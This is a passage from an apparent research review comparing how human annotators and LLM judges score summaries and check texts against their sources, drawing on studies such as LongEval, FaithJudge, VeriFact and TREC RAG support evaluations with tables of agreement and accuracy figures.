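The people were closer on three of the four sets, even though Sunkavalli picked the best model separately for each set. Much of the models' error came from scoring too low. Every model's average score was lower than the people's on all four sets, by about 1% to 42% of the scale, while the two people's averages differed by 1% or less. Other LLM judges have scored fluency just as harshly. In the alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini Pro gave 77% of SummEval's summaries a 3 for fluency, while the experts gave most of them a 5.

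The gap was smaller for correlations, which a rater's strictness doesn't affect. Across the four sets, the best models' correlations with one trained rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, and the other rater's ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. On Set 8, the best model again did better than the other rater.

The conditions favoured the human raters in some ways. They had all trained on the same scoring guide so that their scores would agree. The models got a short version of the guide and could write at most 100 tokens (word fragments), which left little room for reasoning. Some human-scored examples would probably have helped the models. On the Brazilian essays, adjusting each model's scores to match 100 human-scored essays cut the average error from 191 to 160 points on a 1,000-point scale.

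The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones. But more capable models don't necessarily score text better. On the Brazilian essays, Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5 and agreed less with the human scores.

The evidence therefore supports reasonably well that trained raters who score school essays with a shared guide judge internal quality better than models of that generation given a short prompt. It doesn't show the same for human readers in general. The two researchers who rated fluency agreed too poorly with each other to demonstrate an advantage, and the nine people who read 35-word openings could hardly judge coherence. For readability, the important test would be to compare an editor's and a model's predictions with what readers understood.

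## How people check a text against its source

Checking a text against its source takes four steps. The checker splits the text into claims, finds the source passage relevant to each one, decides whether the passage supports it, and combines these decisions into one label. For example, Summary A, the invented summary with the wrong closure length, ends: "It will be shut for seven weeks from 3 June, and buses will run along Station Road in the meantime." This sentence makes claims about the length of the closure, its starting date and the bus route. The news item contradicts the first and supports the other two. Strictly speaking, that one wrong number makes Summary A inconsistent.

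Most raters read the source and the text and give an overall verdict, without working through these steps explicitly. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) found 44 papers in which people had evaluated long summaries. Raters judged each summary as a whole in 37 of them, and judged smaller units in only six.

### Finding the right passage

Krishna and colleagues tested whether people check claims better when shown where to look in the source. They took 50 clauses from summaries of science fiction stories of about 5,200 words and made each clause false by changing a name or adding a negation. They edited the rest of each summary so that it didn't reveal the error. Freelance annotators judged these clauses and 50 unchanged ones, with or without highlighted passages in the story.

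| Help given | Correct judgements | Median time per clause | Median time for the first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Passages highlighted by software | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Passages highlighted by the researchers | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

The highlights saved time at the start, before the annotators knew the story, but didn't make them more accurate. Most annotators who had worked with highlights said they still needed to read the whole source, partly because an isolated passage may not make clear who "he" is. Wrong claims took the most searching, because a checker can stop after finding a sentence that supports a claim but has to search the whole source before concluding that nothing does.

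The 93% shows that capable people can check single claims well, even against a long source. But half of these claims were false, so the annotators had good reason to stay alert. Someone who has just confirmed twenty claims in a row may read the next one less carefully.

Whether a claim counts as unsupported also depends on where the checker looks. SAFE, an automatic method for checking long answers, searches Google instead of comparing the answer with a given document. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a search of Wikipedia. The two versions' counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93, but their counts of unsupported claims correlated at 0.82. Results from web-based checks therefore don't transfer directly to summaries, where a true statement still counts as an error if the source doesn't support it.

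### Deciding whether the source supports a claim

Confident wording makes people less likely to notice errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers marked a sample of 300 texts themselves for comparison.

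The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer cases where a text misrepresented the information it was based on. The gap was larger for confident texts and smaller for cautious ones. The crowd workers reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written in the models' normal style, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd workers seem to have treated hesitation as a sign of error. For example, they might have questioned "the bridge may be shut for about seven weeks" but accepted "the bridge will be shut for exactly seven weeks", although both are wrong.

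The researchers could probably tell from the wording which texts were meant to sound confident, and they expected to find this effect, so they may have checked those texts more carefully. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

A bad general impression can also make people report errors that aren't there. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that models had written for a different request. The crowd workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though a mismatch with the request can't make a response either of those things.

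*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) examined false alarms more directly. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying task marked errors in short texts that models had written from weather data, phone specifications and football results. Six LLMs did the same. The researchers then re-checked 108 marks from the crowd workers and 108 from the LLMs.

| Verdict on the marked error | People | Models |
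|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 52 |
| Partly correct | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong category of error | 17 | 13 |
| Incorrect | 31 | 26 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 | 3 |

The people were right 45% of the time and the models 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual models varied much more, from 5 correct marks out of 18 for GPT-4o to 12 out of 18 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier.

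Many of the marks in the wrong category still pointed to a real problem, so the 45% doesn't mean that people are wrong about most of the errors they report. The researchers also sampled equally from six categories of error, at least for the models, so rare categories count for more than they would in practice. Some categories, such as incoherence and repetition, don't depend on the source.

The re-check covered only errors that someone had marked, so it doesn't measure how often errors were missed. Indirect evidence suggests that people missed many. Kasner and colleagues found that people had marked only about half of the text that models correctly marked in this task and in one on spotting propaganda. Checking 1,000 of the data-based texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini, one of the better models.

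### Averaging bias

A rater who judges every sentence correctly still has to decide how to label the whole summary. Suppose a ten-sentence summary of a longer article about the Harwick bridge is true except for one sentence, which gives the wrong closure length. If a true sentence scores 1 and a false one 0, the average is 0.9 and the minimum is 0. The strict rule uses the minimum, so one false sentence makes the summary inconsistent. A rater who uses the average might accept any summary in which at least half the sentences are true.

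| False sentences out of ten | Average | Label by averaging | Label by the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Consistent | Consistent |
| 1 | 0.9 | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| 6 | 0.4 | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that human labels follow the average across a text's sentences more closely than the strict rule that one false sentence makes the whole text fail. Researchers usually assume the strict rule. Tests based on such labels would penalise an LLM judge for catching the one false sentence in an otherwise accurate text.

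Zhang and colleagues studied datasets with only one human label per summary, so they had five freely downloadable LLMs label each sentence. They then compared the human label with both the minimum and the mean of the sentence labels. If the annotators had followed the strict rule and the LLM judge made no mistakes, the minimum would always match the human label, giving a correlation of 1, and the mean would have a lower correlation. So if the mean's correlation is at least as high as the minimum's, the human labels depart in some way from the strict rule.

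In practice the judges make mistakes, and these affect the minimum much more than the mean. A judge that is wrong about 12% of sentences would find a fault in 72% of perfect ten-sentence summaries (1 − 0.88¹⁰), but their mean score would still be 0.88. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many mistakes a judge could make before the test stopped working. To estimate how many the judges made, they hand-labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each dataset.

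The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge, and the number of judges for which the mean did better.

| Dataset | Texts | Average sentences per text | Correlation with the minimum | Correlation with the mean | Judges favouring the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
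| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The clearest result is on HaluEval, where the original news summaries count as consistent and ChatGPT wrote the inconsistent versions. Because annotators didn't produce these labels, the result can't be evidence of how annotators behave. It suggests that some of the original summaries contain unsupported sentences, such as links to other stories.

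AggreFact-Other is also a poor test. Most of its texts are answers to questions or similar outputs, and more than half of the sentences the researchers checked by hand were fragments or otherwise unusable. Only texts that mix true and false sentences can distinguish the mean from the minimum, and the researchers labeled only 4% of their sample as mixed. For two of the five judges, an absurd rule that accepts a text if even one of its sentences is true matched the human labels best.

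On the other two datasets, the judges were split. The test may not even be valid on AggreFact-CNN, where judges can be wrong about at most 17.5% of sentences. The five judges' estimated error rates were 12% to 16%, but the upper ends of the confidence intervals were 22% to 26%. (The paper's main text states that the intervals stay below the limit, but its detailed table contradicts this.)

A small difference between the two correlations doesn't show that the labels are sound either. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the correlation for the mean was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels followed the averaging rule.

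The manual review is better evidence that summaries labelled "consistent" can contain false sentences. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries with this label in which either all five judges had flagged the same sentence or each judge had flagged at least one. These made up 2% of the "consistent" summaries in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. The researchers re-checked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged and found that 61 were unsupported. Some were factual errors, such as a football win against the wrong team, but others were leftover website text inviting readers to click for more news, which many annotators would reasonably ignore.

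People also miss errors within a single sentence. Zhang and colleagues took over 10,000 sentences that people had labelled individually and split each into about five claims. The mean of the claim scores again did better than the minimum, for every judge on both datasets. The researchers re-checked 20 sentences that were labelled "consistent" but in which every judge had found an unsupported claim, and confirmed errors in nine. In one, Resolution 21-0386 had become Resolution 20-0386. In another, a motion that passed because "the ayes have it" had become unanimous. The judges were wrong about the other 11 sentences, so they may not be accurate enough for this version of the test.

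None of this shows whether annotators forgave the errors or missed them. An annotator who applies the strict rule but misses some errors could produce the same pattern, because a summary with three false sentences gives the annotator three chances to notice one. Suppose every summary has three sentences, a fifth of all sentences are false, and the annotator misses each false one 70% of the time. Even if the judge scored every sentence correctly, the annotator's labels would correlate at 0.49 with the mean of the sentence scores and at 0.46 with the minimum.

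In parts of AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked individual errors, and researchers later labelled a summary inconsistent if it contained any. Those annotators could not forgive an error by weighing it against the rest of the summary, so if they left an error unmarked, they must have missed it or not considered it an error. Clearer instructions could stop annotators from forgiving errors, but wouldn't necessarily help them find more.

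### Wrong labels in existing datasets

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used LLMs to find wrong labels in four datasets on factual consistency. They took 160 examples from each dataset and had GPT-4 and PaLM2 label them using four prompts. When the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers rechecked the example without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

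| Dataset | Type of text | Labels the models disputed | Labels the researchers found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a conversation | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia text | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The range of 6% to 21% is therefore the share of original labels that were wrong. A caption in the paper wrongly describes it as the share of label errors that the models detected. The researchers didn't re-check examples on which the models agreed with the original label, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

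When the models disputed a label, the label was wrong slightly less than half the time (about 84 of about 182 cases, calculated from the percentages). But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong.

The label errors went in both directions. In 58% of them, the original label was "inconsistent" although the source supported the text. For example, one source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent". Averaging bias can't explain these wrong "inconsistent" labels, because it only makes people too lenient.

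GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% with the corrected labels. Some of this rise came from the correction method itself, because every correction changed a label to match the answer of an ensemble that included GPT-4. The method did not catch cases where GPT-4 and the original label were both wrong.

Nahum and colleagues also compared how consistently different groups labelled the examples. The table covers only the disputed examples, which are harder than average. Fleiss's kappa is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for any number of raters.

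| Group | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two experts before discussion | 0.49 |
| Two experts after discussion | 0.85 |
| Three crowd workers per example | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 with four prompts | 0.57 |
| PaLM2 with four prompts | 0.70 |
| Four different models | 0.39 |

The four different models agreed with one another less than the two experts did, although two of the models were small. GPT-4 and PaLM2 each look more consistent across four prompts than the experts were before discussion, but this comparison is less fair because one model may make the same mistake with all four prompts.

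The crowd workers did little better than chance, even though the researchers had rejected almost half of the submitted work for reasons such as copied explanations. When all three workers agreed that a text was consistent, both the original and the corrected labels were "inconsistent" in 38% of cases. These workers had met only basic entry requirements, so the result doesn't apply to carefully selected or trained workers.

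### What studies report about their annotators

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people had evaluated longer machine-written texts. The review covers many tasks and criteria, and only 26 of the papers were about summarisation, but it shows that readers usually learn little about the people who did the evaluating.

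| Information | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Qualities judged | 98% |
| Number of texts or judgements | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | About half |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | About 30% |
| Steps to ensure good annotation, such as training | 22% |

Researchers may do more than they report, but half of the papers mentioned seven or fewer of the 20 items that Mei and colleagues looked for. Even a brief mention counted. Reporting was no better in studies that used human labels to test LLM judges.

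Among papers that explained how they resolved disagreements, majority voting was the most common method. It suits matters of taste better than factual checks, where one person may have found an error that the others missed. Suppose three annotators, working independently, each have a 50% chance of noticing an error and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound summary. A majority vote would catch the error 50% of the time, no better than one annotator. Rejecting a summary if anyone objects would catch the error 88% of the time, but would also reject 27% of sound summaries, compared with 3% for a majority vote.

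Discussion can avoid this trade-off, because the annotator who objects can show the others the passage. When the two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study discussed their disagreements, 69% of the labels they changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". Often one expert had found something the other had missed.

### Experts, time and smaller units

Experience and training seem to help, but these studies don't measure by how much. Krishna and colleagues' freelancers were 93% accurate and Nahum and colleagues' crowd workers were close to chance, but the two groups checked different texts for different kinds of error. The freelancers looked for changed names and added negations, which may be easier to spot than a missing qualification. SummEval's experts also agreed with each other about consistency much more than its crowd workers did, but only after a second round of review.

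That second round also took time, as did the discussion between Nahum and colleagues' experts, so some of the apparent benefit of expertise may come from taking a second look. The crowd workers whose answers Nahum and colleagues accepted spent an average of three minutes on each example and could not discuss it. A study could separate the two effects by giving experts and crowd workers the same amount of time, with and without a second round.

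People's scores are more similar when they judge a text in smaller units. Krishna and colleagues compared ratings of whole summaries with scores based on yes/no judgements of each clause. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points for science fiction stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical articles. For the stories, different people gave the two kinds of rating, which may explain part of the drop.

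Annotators' scores can have a smaller spread without being more accurate, because random mistakes partly cancel out in an average. If a summary has 20 clauses and every annotator misjudges a random 10% of them, their scores will typically differ from the average by only 6.7 points. Smaller units help mainly because each verdict refers to a particular claim, so someone else can check it.

The clause-based score is also an average. A summary with one false clause out of 20 gets 95 points, whether the clause misspells a street name or gives the wrong dose of a drug. To apply the strict rule, researchers have to record separately whether any clause failed. They can then judge how serious each error is.

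To save work, Krishna and colleagues suggest having annotators check a random half of the clauses. This ranked the summaries much as a full check did (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the summaries contained many errors. If a summary has only one false clause, an annotator who checks half of the clauses has a 50% chance of never seeing it.

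## How models check a text against its source

An LLM judge can give a single verdict on a whole text or check it claim by claim. For a single verdict, a researcher puts the source and the text into one prompt and asks whether the text contains anything the source doesn't support. For claim-by-claim checking, a model first splits the text into short statements. The judge then compares each statement with the source, and one unsupported statement is usually enough to reject the text.

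With either procedure, the researcher can add annotated examples to the prompt, such as another summary of the same article in which people have marked the errors. The examples show the judge what counts as an error and may also point it to facts that are easy to get wrong.

### One verdict or many

Checking every claim isn't always the more accurate procedure. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two procedures on four sets of human-labelled summaries. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents on which to base its answer.) The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound summaries a judge accepts and the share of faulty ones it rejects. Guessing would score 50%.

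| Judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary (better of two prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67.8% | 58.6% |

The right-hand column has an advantage because it uses the better of two prompts, but three of the four large models did better on whole summaries with either prompt. Only the small Llama model clearly did better when the text was split up for it.

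One possible reason is that false alarms add up, since a faultless summary fails if even one of its claims is wrongly rejected. Splitting a text into claims can also create errors that the text didn't contain. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital summary that listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't show.

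Claim-by-claim checking still makes a model's verdict easier for a person to verify, because the person can quickly check each rejected claim. When a long summary is only marked "inconsistent", the person has to find the error.

### FaithJudge

All these judges did worst, or close to it, on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten LLM-written summaries each. The articles were chosen because automatic detectors had disagreed about their summaries. The best result on FaithBench was 68.8%, from o3-mini.

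To assess one summary, Tamber and colleagues' own method, FaithJudge, gives the LLM the article and also the other nine summaries of it. The errors that people found in those nine are marked, each with a label and the relevant parts of the article. With these examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%.

This differs somewhat from checking an unfamiliar text. If several models got the same detail wrong, the annotated summaries may contain the error that the judge has to find. The method also requires human annotations for every article, so it suits a leaderboard, where new models keep summarising the same articles, but not a newsroom, where each article is new.

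FaithJudge was more likely to miss an error than to invent one:

| Human label | Number of summaries | Share that FaithJudge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted (contradicts the article or adds something unsupported) | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable (hard to classify) | 67 | 57% |
| Benign (adds something that general knowledge supports) | 84 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 13% |

It therefore missed 19% of the summaries with unwanted errors. Showing it more annotated examples helped it catch more of these summaries but also slightly increased its false alarms.

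The 84% figure excludes the questionable and benign summaries. Under SummEval's definition of consistency, a benign addition would be an error because the article doesn't support it. When benign summaries are counted as faulty and questionable ones are still excluded, FaithJudge caught 74% of the faulty summaries and had a balanced accuracy of about 80%. Some of its apparent mistakes may be correct judgments, since Tamber and colleagues noticed wrong human labels in FaithBench.

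Adding judges didn't help on this dataset. A majority vote of GPT-4o and the two large open models reached 80.7%, and adding o3-mini's vote gave 80.2%, both below o3-mini alone. On some of the other datasets, a panel of three different models beat its best member.

### Agreement with people in 2026

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* Nine models turned small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers. The researchers scored 648 of the results from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts. They used 540 of them to improve the judges' prompt and held out the other 108 for testing.

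The table shows how well the judges agreed with the researchers. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Judge | Weighted kappa (540 texts) | Weighted kappa (108 fresh texts) | Same score (108 fresh texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69% |
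| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48% |

On the fresh texts, the scores in the first four rows are too close to rank. DeepSeek is clearly behind, even though the researchers developed the prompt with it. They suspect that the prompt fit DeepSeek's behaviour on the 540 texts too closely, so the improvement didn't carry over.

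Even the best judges gave a different score from the researchers about three times in ten, though usually by only one point. Faithfulness here also covered more than consistency does in SummEval, because the judges had to take off points for omitted facts and for writing in the wrong language.

Kochelka and colleagues tested only Kimi and DeepSeek on fluency. The two models' agreement with people, with weighted kappas of 0.553 and 0.456, was lower than Kimi's on faithfulness. Both models were also stricter than people on fluency, by 0.50 and 0.72 points, whereas Kimi was slightly more generous than people on faithfulness.

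Kimi's results fit the idea that LLMs are better at judging source-based criteria than internal quality, but as with SummEval, noisier human fluency scores may explain the difference. The judges' strictness on fluency also varied by language, so a gap between a model's fluency scores in Czech and English could partly reflect the judge's strictness.

### Supported or true

A statement can be true even if the source doesn't support it. Suppose a summary of the Harwick article includes the sentence, "The Mill Lane bridge, which opened in 1932, will shut on 3 June." If the bridge did open in 1932, a fact-checker should accept the sentence, but someone checking it against the article should reject it because the article contains nothing about 1932.

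*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standards formally. For a reference text R and any claim c in an answer, R ⊨ c means that R gives enough evidence for c, R ⊭ c means that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c.

- An answer is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim for which R ⊭ c.
- An answer is factually incorrect if it contains at least one claim for which R ⊨ ¬c, or at least one specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is false.

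The two standards give different results for a correct answer with a true but unsupported detail, like the sentence about 1932.

To see which standard LLM judges apply, the researchers had three small models each answer 300 quiz questions, for a total of 900 answers. One annotator labelled each answer as factually correct or not, using the reference answers and, where necessary, other sources. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed well with the first (kappa 0.81). Seven LLMs then judged the answers with different prompts. One prompt was closer to the faithfulness standard. In another, the researchers asked about factual correctness and told the judge not to treat missing information as a contradiction.

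The table shows the errors of three judges, measured against the human labels for factual correctness.

| Judge | Correct answers rejected: faithfulness prompt | Correct answers rejected: correctness prompt | Wrong answers accepted: faithfulness prompt | Wrong answers accepted: correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

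The improvement came from changing the standard from faithfulness to correctness, not from the extra instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a more structured prompt but kept the faithfulness standard, its agreement with people didn't detectably improve. A short prompt with the correctness standard did as well as the longer one. In another test, the researchers removed the extra details from a sample of answers, and the share of correct answers that the judge rejected under the faithfulness prompt fell from 53% to 23%.

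Not every model could follow the new instructions. With the correctness prompt, Llama 3 8B accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 27%.

GPT-5.4 may have scored badly in the first column because it did what the prompt asked. Most quiz references are only a few words long, so almost any elaboration goes beyond them. A researcher checking summaries would want this strictness. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed its behaviour between prompts, which suits someone checking whether answers are true but could be a weakness in a consistency checker. The experiment can't show which model was better at judging whether a reference supports an answer, because the human labels record only whether the answers were correct.

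Two other results suggest that a claim's truth influences models' judgements of whether the source supports it. FaithJudge accepted 60% of the summaries with benign additions. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately included some false facts in the input. Kimi scored texts based on true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but texts based on false facts only 0.16 points higher.

One of the false facts provided was that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013, but the model wrote the real year, 1620. This is an error because the task was to express the facts provided, but a judge that checks whether the sentence is true might well accept it.

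This kind of bias can distort a study's findings. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models write less faithfully when they have to state something false. Kimi rated texts based on false facts only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true ones, while DeepSeek rated them 0.18 points lower. A researcher who used only DeepSeek could have mistaken its bias for a property of the models under study.

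### Judging inferences

A judge also has to decide how far a text may go beyond the literal words of its source. The Harwick article says that buses will run along Station Road until the bridge reopens. "Bus services will continue during the repairs" is a fair inference from this. "Bus passengers will face long delays" is plausible, but the article doesn't support it.

LLM judges can be too literal. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored all the interpretations, and trained people rated 60 of them. The researchers then looked at the largest disagreements.

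In one case, an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this description 4.89 out of 5 on average. Claude gave it a 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated", although the interviewer's words clearly express astonishment.

Claude also overrated interpretations that stayed on topic but said little. One speaker began, "So we're talking about a PD" (professional development), mainly to acknowledge a change of subject. One model's interpretation was that the interviewee was discussing professional development. Claude gave this interpretation a 5 for correctness, while people gave it 2.44 overall.

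However, the people and the model weren't scoring quite the same thing. The human average included a score for preserving nuance, and a dull sentence can lose points for that even if it is perfectly faithful. Tamber and colleagues similarly note that a summariser could avoid every factual error by copying the article word for word. Such a summary would deserve a good consistency score, but that score wouldn't measure its overall quality.

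Claude rejected a fair inference in the earlier example, but it seems to have accepted a much weaker one in another of Han and colleagues' examples. The speaker said only, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and the model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. Claude gave this a 5 for faithfulness. The researchers say Claude rewarded text that resembles the source, but the speaker's words don't mention extensive experience. Because the researchers picked the most extreme disagreements, the examples don't show how often either mistake happens.

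### Comparisons with trained assessors

Most evidence against human checkers comes from crowd workers, so comparisons with trained people are more informative. One such comparison used answers from the 2024 round of TREC, an annual series of tests for search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports. Systems had to answer questions and cite a passage for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST-trained assessors. Both labelled each sentence as fully, partially or not supported by the first passage it cited.

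The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of 6,742 sentences. Given how often each used the three labels, chance would have produced about 34% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.33. The main difference was that the assessors chose "no support" for 35% of the sentences and GPT-4o for 18%, often choosing "partial support" instead.

The two still ranked the systems in much the same order, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. As with SummEval, many mistakes about single sentences cancel out when scores are averaged.

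Another person re-judged 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. For sentences that the assessors had labelled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the assessor 31%, and with neither 18%.

If the extra judge would also have accepted every label that GPT-4o and the assessors shared, the judge would have agreed with roughly 78% of GPT-4o's labels and 70% of the assessors' labels overall. GPT-4o's advantage is modest and depends on one person's opinion, but it goes against the usual assumption that the human label is right when a model disagrees with it.

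Some of the assessors' mistakes came from careless reading. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave those ages. In other cases, assessors chose "full support" for sentences that the passage didn't support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these assessors relied on their own knowledge of the subject, which would mean that people confuse truth with support too.

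GPT-4o made different mistakes. It failed to distinguish the police from security specialists, and it sometimes overlooked a claim at the end of a sentence. It also tended to give partial credit when a passage was on the right topic but supported nothing in the sentence.

For another 4,165 sentences, the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and exact agreement rose to 72%. The assessors may have deferred to the model, but these sentences also came from different questions, so some may have been easier. When the extra judge re-examined disagreements from this group, it again agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors, by 52% to 37%.

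As with summaries, deciding what is relevant seems harder to automate than deciding what a passage supports. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports a separate contest in which automatic systems judged relevance, and the best had agreement scores of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human assessors.

### VeriFact and clinical records

A patient's medical record can contain hundreds of notes, so checking a summary against it is slow. Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians check 13,290 statements from hospital summaries of 100 patients. Doctors had written some of the summaries and an LLM had written the others. Three clinicians checked each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours.

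The researchers' system, VeriFact, splits both the summary and the record into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it finds up to 50 related ones in the record. An LLM, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, then decides whether the record supports the statement, fails to support it or doesn't address it. For example, according to one summary, doctors had given a patient a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, the tube was for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

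Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, because it agreed with the clinicians' combined label up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. But the first figure is for whole sentences and the second is for smaller claims. These are the matching figures for the LLM-written summaries:

| Unit | Clinicians with one another | VeriFact with the combined label |
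|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

VeriFact was well ahead on sentences and level on claims. Even this comparison favors VeriFact, because a combined label is easier to match than a single person's. The VeriFact figures also come from the best of many versions of the system, which the researchers chose using the same data. VeriFact probably performs about as well as a typical clinician, which is still impressive for a general-purpose model from 2024 with no medical training.

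High overall agreement can hide disagreement about errors. Among claims in the LLM-written summaries that at least one clinician called unsupported, the clinicians' agreement was only 34%. When two clinicians agree and the third differs, one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%, so the typical disputed claim probably had a lone dissenter. The majority usually decided the final label, so if the dissenter had found an error that the others missed, VeriFact would usually have been marked wrong for finding it too.

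The amount of the record given to the judge mattered more than any other setting the researchers tried. Agreement rose as VeriFact retrieved more statements, and it was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. It was also higher when VeriFact could search the whole record instead of only the current hospital stay. Some of a judge's apparent reasoning errors may therefore be failures to find the right passage.

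VeriFact did worse on doctors' summaries. Even with "not supported" and "not addressed" merged into one label, agreement was only about 79%. The doctors had talked to patients and colleagues and had seen notes that weren't in the dataset, so their summaries contained much that the available record couldn't confirm. The clinicians checking these summaries also agreed with one another less often, 73% of the time on claims and 67% on sentences.

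### Errors that models overlook

Two studies suggest that people notice factual problems that models don't. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), community members in India wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three LLMs answered them. Native speakers rated the answers, and so did GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model.

The two models gave nearly everything top marks. People's ratings varied much more, and the researchers report that people penalised missing information and subtle factual errors that the models tended to overlook. The models' scores correlated at about 0.13 with people's scores and at 0.40 with each other.

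These results are a reason to avoid using such judges for health advice, but they provide little evidence about checking a text against a source, because the raters had no source document or reference answers. The raters weren't medical experts and were asked only whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct. Many said they found accuracy hard to judge and were more confident about clarity and relevance. They may have caught real errors or doubted correct advice that was unfamiliar.

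The models also agreed with people most on accuracy, although the correlation between GPT-4o and people was only 0.16. If people had a special advantage at spotting factual errors, one might expect the least agreement on accuracy.

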